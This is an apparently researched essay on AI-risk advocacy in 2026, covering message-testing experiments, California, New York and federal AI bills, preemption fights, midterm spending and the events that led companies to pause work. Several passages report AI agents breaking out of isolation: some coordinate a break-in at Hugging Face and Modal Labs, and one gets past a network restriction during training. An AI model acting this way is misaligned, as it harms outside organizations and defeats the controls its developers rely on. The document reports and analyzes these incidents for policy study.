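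This is the best evidence for leading with nearer harms, because the researchers assigned the readings at random and recorded whether people signed. The index ranks the themes but doesn't show how many more people signed after reading about one than about another. The ranking also depends on which themes were tested, since jobs came first in the American test, which had no messages about the environment. And someone angry about a data center's water use may want the data center moved rather than a limit on what the company trains inside it.

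The entrepreneur finds the same pattern outside of experiments. A petition against a proposed data center in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, several times the turnout at PauseAI's London march, though signing takes far less effort than marching.

Hearing about an AI accident may make people more willing to believe that AI could cause extinction. In July and August 2026 a research firm played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the story of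 OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July sounded plausible in August.

The researchers changed other parts of the script at the same time and had no control group, so they cannot be sure that the break-in made the difference. One of the other changes was to admit that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The August groups brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which slightly supports Caleb Biddulph's view, in the argument over MIRI's film, that audiences already have a picture of dangerous machines. Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help people imagine the danger but also leave them thinking it belongs in films.

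People may need more than fear to support a law. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation that tested emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and a credible message raised people's sense of the risk, but showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it. This is some evidence for telling worried people about a workable plan, such as the off switch.

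### Support for a ban or a treaty

Engagious' participants supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted particular rules. Campaigners who want only measures like these may not need to mention extinction.

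A ban is less popular than safety standards. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll the AI Policy Institute ran in June, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices that included the arguments against regulation. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the wording, and the poll did not test whether arguments changed anyone's mind. Still, a lawmaker who wants to defeat a ban can offer standards instead.

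There is less evidence on treaties. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in several countries chose between sets of AI rules that differed in who would make them and what they would prioritize. On average, people preferred international rules to national ones, modestly for AI at work and in policing and more strongly for military AI. Some of Engagious' conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits that the United States set for itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. That is encouraging for MIRI, but neither group was asked to accept an agreement that included a halt.

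### What a changed mind costs

These experiments mostly measured opinion immediately after people read or heard the message. The Existential Risk Observatory did not survey its participants again, but noted that about half of such effects persisted in earlier research.

In this example with invented numbers, a campaign spends $500, or 50 cents a person, to reach 1,000 people with a film. Support for a pause rises by 10 points among those who watch, and half of that gain disappears within a month. The table compares an audience in which everyone watches, as in a paid experiment, with one in which four out of five people scroll past.

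| Invented example | Everyone watches | One in five watches |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who watch | 1,000 | 200 |
| Changed at first | 100 | 20 |
| Still changed after a month | 50 | 10 |
| Cost per lasting change | $10 | $50 |

Most of the 50 would still not base their vote on the issue. In the poll for The Argument, roughly one in fourteen voters who thought extinction was likely also put AI among their top two issues. At that rate, the film would produce three or four voters who care enough to matter to a politician, at about $140 each.

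The United States has about 270 million adults, so a lasting one-point rise in national support means changing 2.7 million minds. That would cost $27 million at $10 each and $135 million at $50. MIRI's entire 2026 outreach budget of $3.2 million, spent at the cheaper rate, would move national opinion by about a tenth of a point. National surveys can't detect a change that small, so the film could work as well as the experiment suggested without affecting their results noticeably.

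News coverage reaches people at no cost to campaigners. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 24% in December 2025 to 34% after the summer's accidents. It tentatively attributes the rise to advances in AI, the accidents and the media attention. The survey is small and rough, but a campaign paying $10 a person would have needed $270 million to produce a ten-point rise.

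Paying to reach the public also makes less sense when changing some people's minds matters much more than changing others'. ControlAI's three staff talked about extinction and persuaded nearly half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met. Even the post that recommends leading with nearer harms describes this work as critical, because that recommendation is about ordinary voters.

### The choice of message

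MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI lead with extinction or loss of control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a wider drive that spring to take the same message to mass audiences through sponsored posts and popular video makers such as Hank Green. The linked advocacy groups AIGSI and AISGF claim, on a page that appeals for support, that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins". None of the experiments above tests this claim properly. Engagious played its groups an optimistic script about AI, which they found weak, but the same researchers tested it alongside their own case for safety rules.

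Trippenbach and colleagues would start with messages about jobs and children, arguing that people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Engagious recommends starting with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then discussing Hugging Face, then catastrophe, and finally the rules that would help.

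The evidence favours starting with nearer harms when the goal is modest laws. It is much less clear when the goal is a halt, because nobody has shown that people who join a campaign over jobs or chatbots later support limits on superintelligence. The LessWrong post suggests that laws on nearer harms could build some of the systems that frontier AI needs, such as testing and incident reporting, but describes this overlap as its least proven claim. Duleba's plan for MIRI assumed the opposite, that only people who understand the whole danger will support a strong enough law, and no experiment has tested that either.

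The case against leading with extinction may also be weaker now than when researchers made it. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved the public even though it showed a catastrophe nobody had lived through. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that it did so because audiences knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. The Hugging Face break-in was tiny by comparison, but it gave campaigners a real case of AI agents attacking a company on their own. Americans ranked the 18 messages in October 2025 and the British trial took place in March 2026, both before the break-in.

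## Bills, laws and elections in the United States

By early December 2026, three states had laws on frontier AI and Congress had passed none. The laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, but do not limit how capable a system may be. Campaigners had supported stronger bills in both states, and comparing those bills with the final laws shows which demands politicians would accept. The midterm elections of November 2026 tested whether the industry could punish politicians who wanted rules.

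### The order that Trump revoked

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley declaration, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4, and hand over the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents demand information from industry. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with large grants from Open Philanthropy, had helped draft the reporting rules.

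If so, a few specialists with access to officials obtained a binding rule without much public pressure, which supports Thiergart's view that expert advice would achieve more than campaigning. But the next president can cancel an executive order without Congress, unlike a law. Within days of the 2024 election, Transformer predicted that Donald Trump would probably repeal this one, and that the repeal would hurt the US AI Safety Institute, which was doing standards and testing work the order had called for. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

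### From SB 1047 to the laws in force

In California, outside groups can officially sponsor a bill, which means they propose it and help steer it through the legislature. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, sponsored SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train.

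Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, pay for an independent audit every year, and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or of damage above $500 million. The shutdown rule resembled the off switch that MIRI had proposed a month before, but the company would have controlled the shutdown.

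Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, while Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported it. In August Wiener accepted several changes, some at Anthropic's suggestion. He dropped a proposed state regulator and the criminal penalties for lying about safety. The amended bill let the state attorney general sue a developer over poor safety practices only after those practices had caused harm or an imminent threat of it. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

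Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. The group recommended incident reporting and more transparency, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill with a newer group, the Secure AI Project, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

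SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main rules apply to developers that train models above the same computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not punish employees who report dangers. They have 15 days to report a serious incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a violation that caused harm could have cost a developer up to 10% of the price of the computing power used in training, or $50 million if that computing power cost $500 million. SB 53 also leaves out SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its shutdown rule and its audits.

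In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the RAISE Act, and Encode campaigned for it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it that December. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the rest closer to California's text, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

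Illinois has since joined California and New York with its own law, SB 315. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a congresswoman's office lists all three states' laws among those that a federal bill would replace.

The campaigners' share of the credit is unusually clear in California, because sponsorship is on the public record and Newsom would have had no reason to commission the report behind SB 53 without SB 1047. They won the part of their demand that burdens companies least. In both states, the final laws left out the rules that could have stopped a release. Transparency laws can still be useful groundwork for a halt, because a government needs to know who is training what. They could also persuade legislators that the problem has been dealt with, but so far legislators in other states and in Congress have gone on to propose stronger rules.

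### The fight over preemption

Technology companies would rather follow one set of federal rules than fifty sets of state rules. Congress can make this happen through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from going further, or a floor, which lets them be stricter. A ceiling could override the only binding limits that campaigners have won.

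In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. ARI and Encode lobbied against it, along with child-safety groups, many state attorneys general and several Republican governors. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. With so many opponents, the result can't be credited to any single group.

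The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's, on automated decisions, where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gives the opposing view that only Congress can override state law. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI.

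A Republican bill in Utah is the clearest case of opposition to safety rules themselves. Doug Fiefia, a state representative, proposed safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, much as in California. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told the leader of the state Senate in a February 2026 letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In the June primary, Fiefia unseated a sitting senator of his own party with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him, although one local primary is weak evidence of whether it helped.

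Much of the push for preemption has causes other than AI safety campaigns. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Few of these dealt with catastrophic risk. Companies would probably have wanted a single set of rules even without warnings about extinction.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making laws on how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about advanced AI. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the ban. He called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate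 Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The bill that followed in July would still have blocked new state rules on audits, openness about risk and incident reports. On 19 November, sixteen days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would instead set federal minimum requirements and let states exceed them. The timing suggests the election strengthened her negotiating position, since Democrats had been more willing than Republicans to let states go further.

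### The federal bills of 2026

The three main bills in Congress would do very different things, but they appeared within about two months of each other, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to what ControlAI and PauseAI want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules and could review models. It would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and endorsements from OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who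 were speaking for themselves. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

Its sponsors have described the banned systems differently. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. In the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the system has to exceed human performance across most domains. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), lists more practical criteria, such as the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. All three versions would ban a machine far more capable than humans, but under the widest, a prosecutor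 could argue that models already on sale are illegal.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems. According to Lieu's office, in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Defying an emergency order would cost $20 million a day. The bill's supporters include ControlAI, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, according to the Icelandic news report *Vilja tryggja að hægt sé að óvirkja gervigreindina* from Vísir.

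The bill would probably not cover the accident that inspired it, the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. Sobel's amendment in Britain had the same gap. The bill also requires the company to have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "the system" means the particular model, a new one would be exempt during the months when people know least about it.

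Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the whole approach. In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), an article against the bill in the libertarian magazine Reason, he doubts that officials could act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack and thinks they are more likely to misuse the power. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident. But it is a weaker objection to requiring companies to build the switch, because they could use it themselves within minutes.

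The third bill, Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says that requirements would grow with the size of the developer. These include risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, which CAIP had asked Congress for until it ran out of money in 2025. The least noticed provision, which may matter most to supporters of an off switch, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could use this power on a model inside a laboratory, which the Kill Switch Act probably would not allow, but a break-in at one company might not qualify as such a risk.

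Companies have also drafted bills. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes one that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. It would require safety plans and outside evaluators. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic funds the election campaigns of politicians who favour regulation.

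| Measure | Who could stop a model, and when | Stricter state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress itself would pause advanced AI; a new department would then approve models | Not a main subject of the bill | Introduced in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after a covered incident with a system on the market | Lieu wants them to survive | In a House committee |
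| FRONTIER Act | Commerce, if it found an imminent catastrophic risk | Blocked in the original; allowed in Trahan's outline | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | The government, if a model posed a serious and immediate danger | Allowed | An outline, published on 19 November |
| White House accord | The companies themselves | Unaffected | Signed in September; voluntary |

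Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah wrote the SAFE AI Act in the table. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Jacobs's office promises civil penalties and quotes her saying that "no industry gets to police itself".

President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In June he signed an order that created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. The audits resemble those in the FRONTIER Act without the penalties, and a company that ignored the accord would break no law. The accord may still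 have some value, because companies that have already hired auditors lose less when a law requires them, but it also gives opponents of legislation a reason to wait.

Obernolte had hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without him, and that her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills expire. On 4 December, the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

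The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic side. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, with every seat filled, 290 members of the House, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. An audit law with Republican co-authors might get the four Republican votes it needs to pass the Senate, but a ban on superintelligence has little chance of getting the 11 needed there to override a veto.

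### The industry's counter-campaign

Critics such as Belrose predicted in 2023 that a campaign for a pause would provoke opponents and become a partisan fight. AI companies and investors have spent money to oppose regulation, which is one sign of a backlash.

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a committee the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024 to make politicians fear it. The plan was to raise an enormous sum and defeat a few prominent critics to deter others. It has separate arms for Democrats and Republicans, and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee's filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) showed $50.3 million raised directly. OpenAI's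 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave about $25 million, and the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz together gave about the same amount.

Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* had noted that his bid and Wiener's would test whether supporting AI safety gets a candidate "crushed by tech company money" or brings in small donors. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) thought the early attacks had helped Bores by making him better known.

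Brad Carson of ARI helped found Public First to counter Leading the Future. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to the Public First network's nonprofit. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future contributed $8 million to the effort against him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

The industry's campaign against Bores, who wrote a law that safety campaigners wanted, is the clearest example of backlash in the American record. The lesson for other politicians was less clear, because the attack also frightened the industry's opponents into giving. Donations to Public First Action surged at the end of June, straight after the primary. OpenAI's staff protested, and Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. The campaign for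 regulation thus provoked a costly reaction, which then raised a great deal of money for regulation. Claim (D), that advocacy would not do more harm than good, holds up better than Belrose's prediction would suggest.

### What the midterms can and cannot show

According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms by its own count, and Leading the Future at least $54 million. The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, as summarized by HR News, found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. The Intercept concluded that the industry had pulled back when it saw how the public felt about AI and data centers. Leading the Future says it focused on primaries because money achieves more there, when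 voters often don't know the candidates, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won (59%). The industry's group, Leading the Future, had a higher success rate: 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%), with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted.

| Candidate | Spending by AI-related groups | Result |
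|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, House primary, New York | Leading the Future $8 million against; Public First $15 million for | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Senate, South Carolina | Leading the Future and a linked committee, $4.1 million to $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, House, Montana | Leading the Future over $500,000 for; Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, House, North Carolina | Leading the Future over $500,000 for | Lost |
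| Jared Moskowitz, House, Florida | Leading the Future over $300,000 for, in the primaries | Won |
| Byron Donalds, governor, Florida | Leading the Future over $2 million for | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, House primary, North Carolina | Public First over $1.6 million for | Won |
| Scott Wiener, House, California | Public First $3 million to a supporting committee | Won |

The win rates mostly reflect which candidates each side chose. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says that Leading the Future saved most of its money for candidates who were already expected to win. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of its 48 candidates ran in seats that their party wins 95% of the time, and the other eight ran in even races. Without any help, about 42 would be expected to win, 38 from the first group and four from the second. A record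 of 41 wins would then be no evidence that the money had any effect.

The national swing to the Democrats makes it hard to tell how much money mattered in the close races. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, while the Democrats it supported did better. Tomorrow Together, a committee that backs limits on AI and data centers, won all six races it entered, but nobody can tell how many it would have won in a year that favoured Republicans.

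Social scientists try to get around this by comparing races in which only the money differs. In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt studied pairs of candidates who had faced each other more than once for the same House seat. Because the candidates and district stayed roughly the same, he could better isolate the effect of spending on the vote. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, won a candidate less than a third of a percentage point. Leading the Future's view that primaries are different is plausible, because party labels don't help voters choose there, but Bores lost with nearly twice as much money on his side.

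Spending can also change what winners do in office, but donors pick people who already agree with them. Foushee promised after the election to regulate AI, but she already co-chaired a Democratic commission on it. Maloy, whom Public First also supported, had introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks before she helped write the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Leading the Future's choices look less successful by this measure. Donalds came out for state AI laws that its donors oppose, and Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails.

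Blocking a law is much easier than passing one, so Leading the Future could get what it wants even from a Congress that mostly disagrees with it. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio won by attacking data centers and the technology companies behind them. These politicians would find it awkward to vote with the industry, but they could easily vote for lower electricity prices without ever mentioning superintelligence.

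Belrose also feared a party-line fight, which has happened over some demands but not others. The Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline all have authors from both parties, and more than two dozen House members joined a cross-party caucus on AI safety in November. Support for a pause is concentrated on the left. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, the new members who favour one tend to be progressives, such as Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect for Michigan. Campaigners for a halt now have more supporters in Congress than ever before, but they also face a growing risk that Republicans will treat their cause as a Democratic one.

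### Why people voted, and what they voted against

In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This isn't directly comparable to The Argument's survey five months earlier, in which 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, because voters in the exit poll could name any number of major factors. More of them cited government corruption, the cost of living, the war with Iran and immigration enforcement than cited AI and data centers. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so people angry about their electricity bills count as AI voters. Some industry figures called the election a verdict on Trump, which could be true even if AI mattered to many voters.

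In the same election, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. This helps explain why both networks mostly stayed out of the general election, but legislators cannot learn from it which harm to prevent.

The local votes on data centers were much more lopsided. People in ten states voted directly on such questions, and in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts they supported new restrictions or rejected a new development. Towns with different politics and different projects nearly all voted the same way, so party loyalty and candidates' money cannot explain much of the result.

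The Center for AI Safety does not claim these votes for its cause, though it would have reason to. The campaigns were mainly about local nuisances, and a company that cannot build data centers in one state can build them in another or abroad. Even if construction stopped everywhere, developers could keep improving their models with better algorithms and their existing machines. The center thinks AI could become dangerous before a shortage of data centers holds it back.

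The two votes would also affect people differently. Residents of a town that rejects a data center can still use chatbots, because the computers can be somewhere else, so they can oppose the building and use AI every day without seeing a contradiction. A halt would keep everyone from getting better models, and voters might feel that as a loss even if they kept the ones they had. In polls that autumn, far more people wanted safety standards than a pause, which is consistent with this difference.

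Local refusals are of some practical use to supporters of a halt because they make computing power more expensive and show politicians that opposing an AI company's plans can be popular. But supporters can learn whether voters want a halt only by asking them, as the nuclear freeze campaign did in 1982 when it put its actual demand on state ballots. Irreplaceable, a new group that wants to stop all frontier AI development, modelled its campaign on the freeze and launched it in the first week of December with a budget of at least $1 million.

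## What moved governments and companies in 2026

Well before the November elections, AI companies and legislators had begun to do some of what campaigners had been asking for since 2023. Between June and November 2026, the heads of leading companies called for ways to slow their industry down, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work, and legislators in Washington and London introduced bills that would let governments stop dangerous systems. The campaigners' work may have helped, but a series of accidents with AI agents and public warnings from people inside the companies came in the same months, and either could have been enough to prompt these changes.

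### Process tracing

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 without the campaigns. Political scientists who have only one case to study often use process tracing. They divide the case into dated steps, find out what the people involved knew and had prepared at each step, and ask which of the suggested causes could have produced that step.

Suppose a council closes a bridge. Residents credit their petition against heavy lorries, and engineers credit a crack they found. If the council ordered the barriers before it received the petition, the petition did not cause the closure. If it ordered them afterwards, either cause is possible, and the minutes of the council's meeting would be better evidence than the dates. If the closure order copies the petition's list of banned vehicles, the residents shaped its terms even if the crack caused the closure.

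What made people act on AI in 2026 and who supplied the terms are separate questions. The evidence on both is limited, because private conversations leave few public traces and people tend to give flattering reasons for their decisions.

### The order of events

Most of the dates before August come from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
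|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reveals that its unreleased model Claude Mythos can find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software |
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents did it |
| 23 July | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
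| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 3 September | Sponsors of three state AI laws ask the companies to agree on a pace |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| Late September | OpenAI stops more of its work after another incident and shelves a release |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks; Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on superintelligence |

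The July break-in began during a test of hacking skills. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Axios, the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April. On 20 September, according to Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent got past a network restriction during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

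*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, notes that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening, in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the blogger Simon Willison.

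Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he urged researchers to demand different conditions and suggested that slowing the race might take agreements between companies or a temporary ban on some advances. He revealed no secrets, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety but worried that competition would push companies to cut corners.

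### The incidents

The incidents best explain OpenAI's pauses. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models close to release, and a hold on OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. The September incident led OpenAI to stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and to stop running them with tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model. Each time, OpenAI stopped work soon after finding a problem in its own systems. Pausing is also expensive, which makes Altman's explanation more believable.

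OpenAI's stated policy changed less than its behaviour. On 3 June it argued that democratic governments must decide the rules and that no single company should set the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When it endorsed the employees' letter in July, it added that the world might one day need to slow AI down, but it still wanted government to lead.

The break-in cannot explain why Anthropic had written a month earlier, on 4 June, that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause AI. The company was worried that AI systems might soon build their own successors, and disclosed that its model Claude already wrote more than 80% of the company's code. Amodei followed with a long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared governments to Treebeard, the slow talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous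 AI* (2026) quotes his call to "activate a slow and rickety policy apparatus". Anthropic's managers could have known about the breaches there that had already happened by then, but they gave AI self-improvement as their reason.

The Trump administration had also acted before the break-in. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that officials had spent two months restricting the newest models. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own. Axios traces the government's new control over releases to what Mythos could do. Trump, who opposed most AI regulation, was therefore limiting releases because of the models' hacking skills before any accident or mass letter.

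The models' growing abilities thus moved governments and companies separately from accidents, insiders and campaigns. Amodei wrote in his September essay that self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Associated Press (2026) reported that Andy Burnham also told MPs in November that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months". He disclosed that AI tools had enabled the cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, though investigators had not yet established who was behind it.

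### The insiders

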